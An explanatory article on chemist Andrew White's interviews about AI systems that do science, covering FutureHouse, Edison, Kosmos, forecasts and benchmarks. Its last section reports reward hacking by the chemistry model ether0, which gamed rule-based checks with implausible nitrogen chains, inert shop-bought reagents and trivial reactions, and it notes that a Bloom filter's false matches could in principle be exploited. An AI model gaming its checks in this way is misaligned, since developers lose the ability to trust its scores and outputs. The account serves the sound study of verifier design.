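# Andrew White's podcast appearances and interviews on AI scientists

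## Andrew White, the systems he helped build, and the interviews

Andrew White is a chemical engineer who builds AI systems meant to do scientific research. He was a professor at the University of Rochester and tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. In 2023 he and Sam Rodriques, a physicist who had worked on tools for studying the brain, founded the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco. In 2025 they spun out a company, Edison Scientific, which sells the software. Since late 2024 White has given a few long interviews about how much of science a machine can do, how anyone could check the results, and what the dangers are.

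### From simulated molecules to GPT-4

White trained in molecular simulation, which calculates the forces between atoms and uses them to update the atoms' positions in tiny time steps. In *Automating Science*, a January 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he recalled doing his doctorate at the University of Washington among experimenters who wanted implant materials that the body would not wall off with collagen. He was simulating perhaps 10,000 atoms and had no idea how to connect the simulation to the experiments. His postdoctoral work addressed this problem with a method for fitting complicated simulations to a few measurements, and his group at Rochester then applied such methods to peptides (short chains of amino acids).

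White took up machine learning in 2019, during a sabbatical at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics. Afterward, he wrote a textbook on deep learning for molecules and materials. He also began giving chemistry tasks to Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, and co-wrote a short article on how language models might change the field. People at OpenAI who worried about chemical and biological weapons then looked for anyone who worked on both language models and chemistry, which White called "a very short list of people" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*. He started red-teaming GPT-4, which means testing it for dangerous abilities, in August 2022.

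The exercise was fairly small. In *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article that quotes White, Murgia (2023) reports that 50 academics and experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

What White learned there shaped the systems he built afterwards. GPT-4's recipes for making molecules sounded plausible, but when he drew the structures and followed the atoms from step to step, he found that the chemistry was made up. The model could discuss the rules of a reaction and still miscount the atoms. For a couple of months he thought it was of no use to chemists. He changed his mind again after he connected it to outside software.

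### FutureHouse, Edison and White's stake in the subject

Rodriques had helped devise the focused research organisation, a nonprofit with $20 million to $50 million and about five years to answer one question too big for a university group and with no commercial use. He wanted to found an organisation of that size with a more open-ended goal. White says he supplied the topic, automating science, and that they pitched it to Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. FutureHouse's *We're building an AI scientist* credits Eric and Wendy Schmidt with making its first two years possible, and lists Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation among its other funders.

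The founders saw reasons both for and against selling anything. In late 2024 White told The Cognitive Revolution that revenue might pay for more engineers, or might turn out to be "just chasing a mirage". A few months later, in Duoto's interview *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, Rodriques said that FutureHouse operated as a nonprofit to keep commercial pressure away from the technology, but he expected that enough demand would one day force a for-profit spinout. That spinout was Edison, which he and White co-founded in June 2025, when White resigned his tenured post. Rodriques and White (2025) introduced the company publicly on 5 November in *Announcing Edison Scientific*.

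FutureHouse describes the two organisations as independent, with separate missions, operations and governance. They share an office, and the nonprofit has access to the company's technology. Their leadership also overlaps. Milken Institute's *Samuel Rodriques* lists Rodriques as chief executive of both, and White introduced himself on Latent Space as "now running two startups".

White has a commercial interest in nearly everything he discusses. In *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) launched Edison's main product at $200 a run and warned that the price would probably rise. White (2026) reports in *How to build agents for scientific discovery in 2026*, the slides for an April talk, that Edison raised $70 million in December 2025 and has 65,000 users. In May, *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) announced a partnership with the drug company Incyte, and in June Edison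 Scientific (2026) announced another, with Population Health Partners, to create new biotechnology companies. White's commercial interest doesn't make his account wrong, and he volunteers faults in his own systems, but his estimates of what they can do come from someone who is selling them.

### The interviews

Five long conversations run from December 2024 to January 2026.

- The Cognitive Revolution published White's first podcast appearance on 5 December 2024. The host, Nathan Labenz, had met him as a fellow tester of GPT-4, and they spent nearly two hours on FutureHouse, on its literature-search software and on why biology resists simulation. The show's site has a full transcript.
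- Asimov Press followed on 19 March 2025 with Duoto's joint interview of White and Rodriques about what had been easy and hard in building their software. It is a written exchange, edited for brevity and clarity.
- The Existential Hope Podcast's *Andrew White on Building an AI Scientist to Automate Discovery* (2025) came out on 10 September 2025. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute asked about a drug candidate for a form of blindness, about flawed tests of AI and about scientific publishing. According to The Existential Hope Podcast, its site carries a full transcript.
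- The Pauling Principle, hosted by Javier Tordable, had released its episode by 19 October 2025, the date of the last update to Live Forever Club's *Building an AI Scientist*. That page is a third party's summary, so it is a guide to the subjects (Google's rival system, whether an AI needs to understand science or only predict it, misuse) and no source for White's wording.
- Latent Space released its episode on 28 January 2026, with RJ Honicky and Brandon Anderson as hosts. It covers White's career, Kosmos and the judgement of which results are interesting. A full machine-made transcript exists. The show notes put paraphrases of White inside quotation marks, so the transcript is the safer place to look for what he said.

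### What White means by an AI scientist

White estimates that people have used the phrase "AI scientist" for systems that do science since about 2008. In a social media post, White (2025) pointed to Adam, a robot for studying yeast, whose makers published their work on it in 2009. Almost any chatbot with a search tool can now be called an AI scientist. White's own definition, which FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* sets out, is much stricter. Given only "a general direction of discovery", the system must produce "experimental results, analysis, and a paper describing a novel discovery", and the discovery must be one "that could pass peer review in a specific domain".

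FutureHouse adds that no system, including its own, has fully met this standard. The launch post for Kosmos is a little inconsistent with that, since its title calls Kosmos an AI scientist. The looser usage is probably harmless as long as readers know which meaning is intended.

The same page divides the work into four layers. The top layer is the quest, such as understanding how the brain works, and a human is responsible for it. Below that is the AI scientist, which forms hypotheses, tests them and keeps revising its understanding of the problem. The third layer consists of assistants for particular jobs, such as searching the literature or designing a protein. At the bottom are tools, including laboratory experiments and models like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

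AlphaFold's place at the bottom reflects White's firm distinction between modelling one system and automating research. Many groups use machine learning for the former, to model a cell, for example, or the way a protein folds. "We're trying to automate the cognitive process of scientific discovery," he told Latent Space, meaning a repeated cycle of making a hypothesis, choosing an experiment, analysing the results, and revising the hypothesis or one's confidence in it. While a model of a cell answers questions about cells, this cycle should work on any question for which someone can get data.

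White came to this work from simulation. In September 2025, he estimated that simulating one day in the life of a human cell, atom by atom, would take 10^38 arithmetic operations. He thought this might be feasible in 2074, with 200 terawatts of power.

### ChemCrow and PaperQA

ChemCrow was White's first agent, meaning a language model that uses tools and chooses its own next steps. It gave GPT-4 a literature search, the ability to run code, and programs that work backwards from a molecule to find a way of making it. The model followed a pattern called ReAct, in which it wrote down some reasoning, called a tool, read the output and then decided what to do next. The tools handled the bookkeeping that GPT-4 had got wrong on its own.

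On The Cognitive Revolution, White described a test in which ChemCrow had to make a dye that nobody had made before, that could be made in two reaction steps, and that absorbed light at a chosen wavelength. ChemCrow fitted a machine-learning model to data from a published paper to predict absorption. It then searched for a candidate, wrote the procedure and sent it to a robotic laboratory that IBM ran remotely. The resulting dye absorbed light about 15 nanometres from the target wavelength. A person did the last step by hand because the team was in a rush, but White says the robot did the whole synthesis in other examples. The preprint appeared in the spring of 2023 and soon led to White visiting the White House.

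The name is a response to the well-known jibe that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat their training data without understanding it. White told Duoto that crows use tools, and the name came to be used for a family of agents.

PaperQA, which White wrote in a hotel room during a winter visit to Copenhagen, uses scientific papers to answer questions and cites a page for every sentence. Such systems usually find the passages that look closest to the question and give them all to a language model. White found that a single wrong passage could ruin the answer. For example, a model asked how many patients were in one trial's placebo arm could give the number from a different trial.

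PaperQA therefore gathers every passage that might matter, has a language model summarise each one separately and score its relevance, and passes only the best summaries to the model that writes the answer. White told Labenz that starting from 75 sources and cutting to 10 works better than starting from 25 and cutting to 15, because the larger cut removes more distracting material. The extra processing takes time and money. At the end of 2024, a question cost between 15 cents and a dollar and took a minute or two, while a commercial search product would take seconds.

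Clever algorithms contributed less to PaperQA's improvement than one might expect. Early on, it scored about half as well as human experts. According to White, extracting text from papers more accurately and finding more free copies nearly doubled its performance over roughly a year. By March 2025, he was reporting scores of 90 percent for the agents and 67 percent for paid, PhD-level biologists on about 250 hard literature questions, though he said the questions were closer to trivia than to real science.

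FutureHouse then split the design into reusable parts. Its 2024 Aviary software separates the environment (the tools for a given task) from the agent (the part that makes decisions, along with its memory). White's rule of thumb was that anything you want to train goes in the agent and everything else goes in the environment. The lab could now build agents for a series of tasks, including protein design, DNA cloning and data analysis. It also trained a chemistry model called ether0 to work with molecules.

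### Robin and Kosmos

White likes to build things piece by piece, and called himself "a LEGO guy" on Latent Space. He planned to build one agent for each part of the scientific process. Rodriques pushed the team to attempt the whole process at once, and the first result was Robin.

Robin contains little that was new. It runs existing agents in a fixed order, which White says would fit in a short Python file. The program lists many hypotheses and discards those that the literature already contradicts. It proposes experiments that suit the laboratory's inventory, people carry them out, and an agent analyses the data and starts the next round. The principle is that a machine can try more ideas than a specialist even if it can't reason better than one. FutureHouse used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and it proposed ripasudil,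 an existing glaucoma drug. People have disagreed about how good that result is.

Robin was limited by how much information it could keep track of. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so a chain of reasoning that depends on everything before it eventually "runs out of road", as Rodriques and Hinks put it. Kosmos gets round this with a world model, a condensed record of what it has learned about its research question, which it updates as it goes. Hundreds of separate agent runs can contribute to this record without each having to reread all the others. At launch, one run of Kosmos read 1,500 papers and executed 42,000 lines of analysis code.

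White compares the world model in Kosmos to git, the software programmers use to share a codebase. A programmer who joins a large project can work from the current files and add to them without studying every past change, because the files already contain the outcome of those changes. Agents in Kosmos use the world model in much the same way.

The analogy with a git repository is limited, because a repository doesn't make predictions. When Honicky suggested that the world model was a kind of memory, White half agreed, then said that it was also a model that takes an input and returns a prediction. It is hard to judge from outside whether Kosmos's world model predicts in any strong sense, since White would not say how Edison builds it, calling that the company's "secret sauce".

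White said the team first tried to build a world model around the literature, got middling results from several methods, and gave up for a while. Ludovico Mitchener, who later led the engineering of Kosmos, stubbornly continued for another week or two. His version worked because it included the data-analysis agent. White explained that with papers alone, "there's just not really experiments you can do".

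Suppose the world model contains a guess that certain genes become less active with age in the brain cells where Alzheimer's disease begins. If nobody has published on this, a literature search finds nothing and the guess remains just as uncertain. But if an agent has measurements of gene activity from young and old mice, it can write code to compare the two groups, and the result counts for or against the guess. That result changes the world model and which question is worth asking next. Rodriques and Hinks report a finding of this kind about a family of genes called flippases.

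At its launch, Kosmos's "experiments" were mostly computations on data that others had already collected, whereas Robin's cycle included work in a real laboratory. White's definition requires experimental results as an output, so Robin came closer to meeting it in that one respect, although Kosmos automates far more of the thinking.

Edison has since rebuilt the system. In May 2026, White and colleagues called the first version "Legacy Kosmos", a program that took one prompt and worked for days, whatever the prompt was. Someone who asked whether it was safe to take two Claritin tablets in a day got a complex pharmacological model built from patents and clinical trials. The new version puts the world model inside a persistent agent that people can talk to while it works. It accepts corrections, and may email a relevant new paper a day after delivering its answer.

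The new Kosmos has also dropped the hand-made tools. It has essentially one tool, the ability to execute code, and it writes whatever else it needs. White had anticipated this in 2024, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that better models might soon do chemistry without the "rails" that ChemCrow had provided. Each agent now works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with its own software and often its own graphics processor, and it can start subagents in other sandboxes to run, say, ten literature searches at once. They all share one file system, so the design is fairly close to the git repository in White's analogy. Passwords stay outside the sandboxes, and a drug company can run the whole platform on its own premises with its own data.

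The May account defines the world model more clearly than the podcast does, as the agent's predictions for the outcome of an experiment. It doesn't mention memory, and it still doesn't explain how the agent makes those predictions. The conversational design also fits poorly with White's definition of an AI scientist, which allows the human to supply only a general direction. White and colleagues now describe Kosmos as something that "feels like a colleague".

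## How fast and how far science can be automated

FutureHouse's mission was to build "semiautonomous" AIs for science within ten years. In late 2024 Labenz asked White about the "semi". White answered that FutureHouse wasn't trying to automate the laboratory. He also doubted that, even in ten years, he could tell a system to "explore the metagenome" and come back a year later to find that it had annotated everything interesting in the planet's genetic material. He pictured people bringing a disease and a group of patients to the system, then working through mechanisms, targets and possible drugs with it.

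On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz pointed out that one of the system's tools could be a request for an experiment, which a person would then carry out. White agreed, said FutureHouse was exploring the idea, and called the difference between semiautonomous and autonomous "a minor point of contention".

### How the forecast moved

A year later he was much more confident. When Rodriques and White announced Edison in November 2025, they recalled expecting to need ten years to build agents that could do research even semiautonomously, but wrote that their original vision now felt "immediately within reach". Almost everything they tried had "just worked", which surprised people used to laboratory biology. Founders tend to write this way when launching a company, but White said much the same two months later, when he told Latent Space that Rodriques regretted putting ten years in the original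 announcement and that "we're ready to automate a lot of science with existing LLMs". By April 2026 White had dropped the "semi". In *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*, slides for a talk at Altos Labs, White (2026) defined an AI scientist as autonomous, long-running and able to execute experiments, and gave Kosmos as the example.

White explains the change by saying that he overestimates progress over months and underestimates it over years. That fits 2023 to 2025 well enough, when each month felt slow to him but the total progress was enormous. It's less useful for forecasting, because someone who knows they guess too low over years still doesn't know how much to add, and the correction only works while progress keeps up its pace.

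In 2024, White predicted that a model's chemistry would improve all at once when it could count atoms and electrons reliably, and that models after o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, might not need specialised tools to move atoms around. He had tested o1 before its release and watched it come close to finishing some ambitious tasks, then get stuck on a single step. He thought that running it 32 times and taking the most common answer might have got it past such slips, but he hadn't had the chance to try.

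This turned out about half right. FutureHouse still went on to train ether0 because, as White told Latent Space, the leading general models couldn't work with molecules very well. The 2026 version of Kosmos replaced the hand-made tools with code that it writes and runs itself. So chemists no longer have to build the tools by hand, but the model hasn't been shown to work without software.

### What would count as progress

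White uses benchmarks constantly but has a low opinion of them. FutureHouse built LitQA, a set of literature questions that he likened to trivia, because it needed a fast, automatic way to guide its engineering. He told Duoto that the organisation's five-year measure was novel discoveries. He compared this to judging a PhD student by their work in a laboratory, because grades and the first-year exam are poor predictors of how good a scientist they will be.

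He made a similar case on The Existential Hope Podcast in 2025, where he criticized Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined expert review with AI analysis and found that about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry answers were misleading or conflicted with the published literature. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

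Even the lower figure is bad for an exam that people use to compare the best models. But a wrong answer key can be fixed, and FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions to do that. White's complaint about trivia is more fundamental, since even with a perfect key the exam would only test whether a model can recall facts. His alternative is hard to use because discoveries come slowly and people argue about which ones are new, as they did over Robin's glaucoma drug. In practice he goes back to benchmarks to show a trend. The April slides, for example, show "model intelligence" doubling every seven months.

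### Why measurement limits biology

White's main argument about speed is that a shortage of measurements limits biology before a shortage of intelligence does. He gave Labenz the example of a single protein. Understanding it takes more than a crystal structure, because the protein moves and you need the whole range of shapes it takes. Cells also attach chemical groups to it that change how it behaves. A chain of water molecules may carry protons to its active site, at a different speed than they travel through ordinary water. White finds "complexity at every single level", and each level can matter to the result. He therefore rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent model "could just wake up 1 day and know how to cure cancer".

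By January 2026 he had added that, in a field as dependent on experiment as biology, the top 1 percent of people at predicting experimental results do about as well as the top quarter or fifth. He argued that a much smarter model wouldn't gain much from its extra intelligence either. It might propose a first experiment that is "maybe slightly more clever", but it would still need the result to go further, as human scientists do.

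White has changed his mind about timing much more than about how biology works. His caution in 2024 and his confidence in 2026 both rest on the premise that cleverness matters little in research and measurements matter a great deal. If that is right, automating research doesn't have to wait for better models, but no model can reach the answer by reasoning alone.

The claim about guessing is the weakest part of his argument, because he gave no data for it. Even if it is true of people, the benefits of greater intelligence could level off within the human range and increase again beyond it. A system that has read every relevant paper may also predict better because it has more information, whether or not it is more intelligent. White could easily accept that last point, since he is more or less selling such a system. In his April slides, he lists the growing number of papers and ever larger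 data sets under the heading "Intellectual bottlenecks are growing", and says that good hypotheses are hard to choose. That seems to conflict with the January interview, unless he means that scientists lack the time to read and analyse more than they lack brilliance.

### Simulation against AlphaFold

White's favourite evidence comes from his former field. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, tried to solve protein folding by simulating the motion of the atoms. By his estimate, it had at least as much money as DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built AlphaFold. It designed its own chips with the simulation algorithms built into the silicon, and ran very large, fast simulations. White assumed the group would eventually solve the problem with a special machine, and that perhaps the government would buy five of them and fold a protein or two a day.

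AlphaFold predicted protein structures on a desktop computer. DeepMind had trained it on structures that experimenters had determined over decades by X-ray crystallography, which infers where atoms are from how a crystal scatters X-rays. White says that training a good folding model now takes about 10,000 hours on a graphics processor, which makes the problem "barely an inconvenience". Two well-funded groups had tried different methods, and learning from measurements worked far better than calculating from physics.

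White had explained to Labenz why the physics fell short. Enthusiasts once drew charts predicting that computers would simulate parts of cells by 2030 and whole cells by 2050. But standard simulations of moving atoms leave out chemical reactions, which make up much of biology. Researchers then added approximate rules for reactions, and found that how a proton hops through water depends on quantum effects those rules miss. White once used about five months of supercomputer time to simulate water that way. He says he learned only which settings reproduced some of water's known properties.

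But the AlphaFold story can also be read as showing that measurement limited the field only until there was enough of it. Once the crystallographers had done their work, a model could predict structures that nobody had measured, and a great many experiments became unnecessary. White himself concludes from the story that people are bad at estimating the difficulty of problems that humans didn't create, and this must apply to his doubts about cells as well.

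In 2024 White was less sure about how fast and how far science could be automated than his most memorable remarks suggest. Labenz asked whether computed experiments might soon raise the success rate of real ones by a factor of 10 or 100, and White said he hadn't worked that out. He said an accurate calculation of whether a small molecule binds to a protein cost about $10 to $15 in computing, while the equivalent experiment cost perhaps $20 and might fall to $5. Both prices had been dropping at the same rate. He was more pessimistic about large models trained on genomes and other biological data, which he expected to be just one more tool, because companies had tried many such ideas and none had yet transformed drug discovery. He allowed that some of these companies might already have the right idea, in which case nobody would know for 30 years.

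### Robots, reagents and patients

In January, White said the main bottleneck in the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it and choosing the next was probably "something silly", such as knowing what is in the laboratory and how long each reagent takes to arrive. A model with that information would outperform a smarter model without it.

White told Labenz that in drug development it takes about seven years to get from an idea about a disease mechanism to the end of a Phase 2 trial, the first real test of whether the drug works, and by then many of the people who had the idea have left. He called the time needed to enrol the first patient the most important bottleneck, and guessed that it was about 60 days. He said that someone who wanted to save the world through drug discovery should work on better online advertisements for clinical trials. He also wanted the US Food and Drug Administration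 to release the safety data that companies file before testing a drug in people, at least for drugs already on the market, so that others could train models on it.

White said in 2024 that he was "pretty bearish on laboratory robotics". Many companies had tried to automate physical laboratory work and gone out of business as a result. Those that survived, such as Emerald Cloud Lab and Ginkgo Bioworks, automate most of the steps and leave people to do the rest, since a task that takes a person two minutes may take years to mechanise. Rodriques explained the difficulty to Duoto by saying that a biologist tilts a tube towards the light to see what is in it, and a robot with a camera struggles to do the same. He also said that an assembly line suits someone who wants 100,000 cars, but most basic research consists of experiments that somebody does once. For that reason FutureHouse was interested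 in humanoid robots, which could in principle use an ordinary laboratory.

By January 2026 White thought that an AI scientist might not need a robotic laboratory. It could email a contract research company, or tell a person what to do and watch a video of the experiment, though it would still have to wait for the results.

### Amodei's faster forecast

Labenz twice raised the more expansive view of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years begin only once there is something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which in 2024 he thought could come as early as 2026. In early 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still put it as little as one or two years away, or possibly much further, so slow progress in biology that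 year wouldn't refute his guess.

Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat them. But he thinks that more talent could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold. He estimates that a small number of these, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress. They are mostly new ways to measure living things or to intervene in them precisely, like the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, many AI researchers could pursue them at once.

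He also uses AlphaFold as proof that AI can beat decades of careful physics modelling. White would fully agree and give the credit to the crystallographers.

White and Amodei both expect AI to direct experiments that people carry out, and both accept that each experiment takes time that thinking can't eliminate. They differ over how greater intelligence would help. White's evidence is about predicting the result of a given experiment, while Amodei's is about inventing new kinds of experiment, so both could be right. A scientist who predicts the result of a mouse study no better than her colleagues might still be the first to see that a bacterial immune system could be used to edit genes. White allowed for this when he told Labenz that biology's lessons might take 30 years to learn, "or until we figure out a new way to do experiments".

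White's account of optogenetics, which uses light to control brain cells, complicates Amodei's side. Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist who helped pioneer the technique, told White that his group wrote down the goal and then listed every way of getting a signal into tissue, including magnetic fields, radio waves and light. If major inventions come from working through a list, a machine would need little genius to make them. But when FutureHouse tried Boyden's listing method with its agents, many of the resulting hypotheses made no sense, and somebody still had to know which ideas to rule out.

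### The evidence of 2026

White told Labenz in 2024 that an AI system might be left to do mathematics and deliver a batch of theorems every quarter, because mathematics doesn't require laboratory work. He thought this wouldn't work in biology. AI systems have since proved major open problems in mathematics, but there is nothing comparable in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) gives a reason similar to White's. A program can check a candidate solution in mathematics using almost no resources, so a system can produce and score huge numbers of them, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed findings made by several AI scientists, but the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

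Machine learning research resembles mathematics here, since its experiments run on computers and need no reagents. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript. One of its manuscripts passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025. The system comes close to meeting White's definition of an AI scientist.

These cases fit White's contrast, but they don't show that measurement explains the whole gap between mathematics and biology. Models are also easier to train when their answers are easy to check, so today's systems may simply be better at mathematics. In that case, some of the gap could close without new laboratory equipment.

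Medicine offers the clearest example of a delay that intelligence can't remove. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and called the trial the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, doctors at 47 centres in China plan to enrol 320 patients and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks.

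Amodei's partial answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes many patients and a long time. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. A drug that stopped lung scarring might get through trials faster than one that only slows it, and companies can run many trials at once. Rentosertib's timetable supports White's point about how long a single drug takes, but it is weak evidence about how many drugs could be in trials at the same time.

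The best evidence against White's doubts about robots comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers there added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot built for drug discovery. They gave the system the genome of brewer's yeast, information about its metabolism, and earlier studies. With minimal human help, it picked questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and revised its understanding. Ross King, the senior researcher, also built Adam, the earlier yeast robot White has cited as a forerunner.

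This is a real closed cycle in biology, and White's 2024 remarks gave no reason to expect it so soon. But yeast grows quickly and biologists know it unusually well, and King's robots took many years to develop for a narrow range of experiments. Rodriques's one-off experiment in an ordinary laboratory is harder to automate, and the yeast results don't show whether it can be done.

### What scientists would do

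White expects scientists to keep their jobs because he thinks "there's an unlimited amount of scientific discoveries to be made". A self-driving taxi, by contrast, takes work from a driver because people will only spend so much time in cars, he argues. For science, he cites Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something in total when it becomes more efficient to use. Scientists would become "agent wranglers", each exploring perhaps 100 ideas at once and making 10 or 100 times as many discoveries.

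FutureHouse likewise says that an AI scientist multiplies what human scientists can do and doesn't replace them. King agrees that this is true "for now", and expects people to keep setting priorities and judging what results mean.

White's argument has a gap, because unlimited demand for discoveries could become demand for computers rather than scientists. Jobs for scientists depend on whether each extra discovery still needs a person. White answers that science is partly like art, with other scientists as its audience. An engineer could follow a machine's recipe for a material strong enough for a space elevator, but an explanation of the origin of life is worthless unless a person understands it. Honicky asked why a human had to be involved at all. White said that someone must judge whether the science is good, then partly conceded: "maybe you're right. Maybe there is no point for humans."

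His argument about measurement gives scientists a better reason to think their jobs are safe, at least for a while. If experiments limit the pace of research and robots do them badly, laboratories will need more people as the supply of hypotheses grows. But scientists may not want these jobs. Labenz joked in 2024 that the human jobs of the future might be carrying things between machines and tapping out the gunk, for a process that nobody involved understands.

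On Latent Space, White said he would tell a first-year PhD student that "everything's going to be just fine". But he also considered the employer's side. The head of research at a drug company might have a million dollars to spend on either computing for an AI scientist or ten more people. Hiring people is hard, and in that position, White said, "I might just choose to go with the AI scientists".

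## How machine-made science can be checked: reward hacking, human judgement and experiments

A research head who buys computing instead of hiring ten people still has to check whether the results are right. White has checked machine-made science with programs, people's opinions and experiments, and has had trouble with each. A model in training learned to exploit the gaps in his programs. People judged hypotheses largely by how they were written. Experiments gave the clearest answers but took weeks. By January 2026 he had "a lot more faith" in what he calls a verifier in the loop, meaning any check against something other than opinion: a data analysis, a literature search, a software test or a laboratory experiment.

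### Training ether0

White learned most about using programs to check answers from ether0, the chemistry model that FutureHouse released in June 2025. Other laboratories had made rapid progress in mathematics and coding by training models with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer. He wanted to try the same in chemistry, and told Latent Space that "conceptually, it was a very short project".

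Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* how they started with a general model from the French company Mistral. It has 24 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training. The model reads and writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as a line of text, so ethanol is CCO.

The team first taught the model to reason at length by training it to imitate 14,021 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They didn't remove wrong answers, because R1 got less than 1 percent right on many of the tasks and they only wanted a starting point. Then they used reinforcement learning to train seven specialist copies, each on one task or a few related ones. Next, they trained a single model on the specialists' correct answers and finished with more reinforcement learning on all the tasks, which took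 384 graphics processors four days.

In the reinforcement learning stages, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. A program usually gives an answer a score of 1 if it is in the right format and passes the check, and 0 otherwise. The training method then compares each score, r, with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two answers out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns almost nothing from the question. This could happen with up to 90 percent of a batch, so the team kept a stock of questions on which the model had recently had mixed results.

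The accuracy score doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the general point that a verifier can't distinguish an honest answer from one a model got by breaking into the answer key.

The number of training problems differs between versions of the paper. The preprint and Edison's *ether0* page give 640,730, while the conference version by Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) gives 577,790. The preprint's figures for each task add up to about 632,000, so "roughly 600,000" is safer than any of the exact totals. The count of 375 tasks can also be misleading, because 364 of them are multiple-choice tasks, such as predicting a molecule's scent, that together supply less than 3 percent of the problems. Most of the training went into a few open-ended tasks, such as designing a molecule or finding a way to make one.

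On every open-ended category, ether0 beat the general models and the specialised chemistry models in the comparison. It predicted the products of reactions with 70 percent accuracy after training on 46,000 examples, while an older specialised program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions reached 64.1 percent. On multiple-choice questions it was about level with OpenAI's o1, scoring 50.1 percent to o1's 52.2 percent. It also beat human experts at designing molecules, but the "human" score is an average of four contractors who had a drawing program and weren't allowed to look anything up. In training, ether0 lost the base model's ability to hold a conversation.

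### How the model got round the checks

In one task, ether0 got a formula giving the number of each kind of atom and had to propose a molecule that matched it. A program can check the answer by counting the atoms and making sure that the bonds and electrons add up. But ether0 learned to match the formula in any way that passed the check, for example by putting all the nitrogens in one part of the molecule and all the oxygens in another.

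The model also kept proposing compounds with six nitrogens in a row. By White's rule of thumb, two in a row is bad, three is explosive and four can't be made. He told his colleagues, many of them computer scientists, that six was impossible. Then one of them sent him the news from *Nature* that chemists had made a six-nitrogen compound. White was amazed by the chemistry but gave the model no credit, since it had only found another way to get a high score. The story is still a little awkward for anyone who writes such checks, because a rule against six-nitrogen chains would have been right nearly all the time but would have wrongly rejected this compound.

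The paper supports this part of his account. Narayanan and colleagues added a test that breaks each proposed molecule into rings and small groups of atoms to check whether a chemist could plausibly make it. They also removed answers with undesirable structures before training the combined model. Such structures reappeared when reinforcement learning resumed, so in the last steps the team gave the model a bonus reward for better molecules.

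Retrosynthesis, the task of working backwards from a molecule to a reaction that makes it, went through more rounds. White told the story in this order:

1. At first, ether0 removed one atom from the target and proposed buying what was left and putting the atom back. The ingredient usually didn't exist.
2. The team required at least one ingredient to be purchasable. They didn't require all of them to be, since chemists do sometimes order custom compounds. The model added nitrogen, which anyone can buy and which took no part in the reaction.
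3. The purchasable ingredient then had to take part. The model proposed acid-base reactions, in which a shop-bought acid does nothing more than move one atom.
4. Finally, every ingredient had to be purchasable, which meant building a catalogue of everything that chemical suppliers sell.

The program had to consult this catalogue constantly during training, so White stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact way of testing whether something belongs to a very large set. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. Several formulas turn each compound in the catalogue into positions in the row, and the program sets those positions to one. To look up a new compound, the program calculates its positions with the same formulas. If any of them holds a zero, the compound is not in the catalogue. If they all hold ones, it probably is, though other compounds may have set those digits by chance. With ten digits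 per compound and seven formulas, the filter wrongly matches a little under 1 percent of compounds that aren't in the catalogue. A model in training could in principle learn to find those false matches, although White doesn't report that ether0 did.

White had already written about this in June 2025, when he announced a 3,500-word essay on "all the ridiculous ways" the team had to avoid reward hacking. A summary of the essay in the blog post *links for july* describes the same final arrangement as the podcast, with a reward for purchasable ingredients and a Bloom filter built from chemists' catalogues. The preprint also states that all the ingredients had to be purchasable. The comic sequence of failed rules, however, is as White told it from memory on the podcast seven months later.

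In another failure discussed on the podcast, a model did badly on test questions, and the team suspected the algorithm or its settings. The cause was that someone had sorted the reagents alphabetically in the training data but not in the test data. The model had relied on the order instead of learning the chemistry. A stricter verifier wouldn't have helped, because the marking was correct and the training questions gave away the answers.

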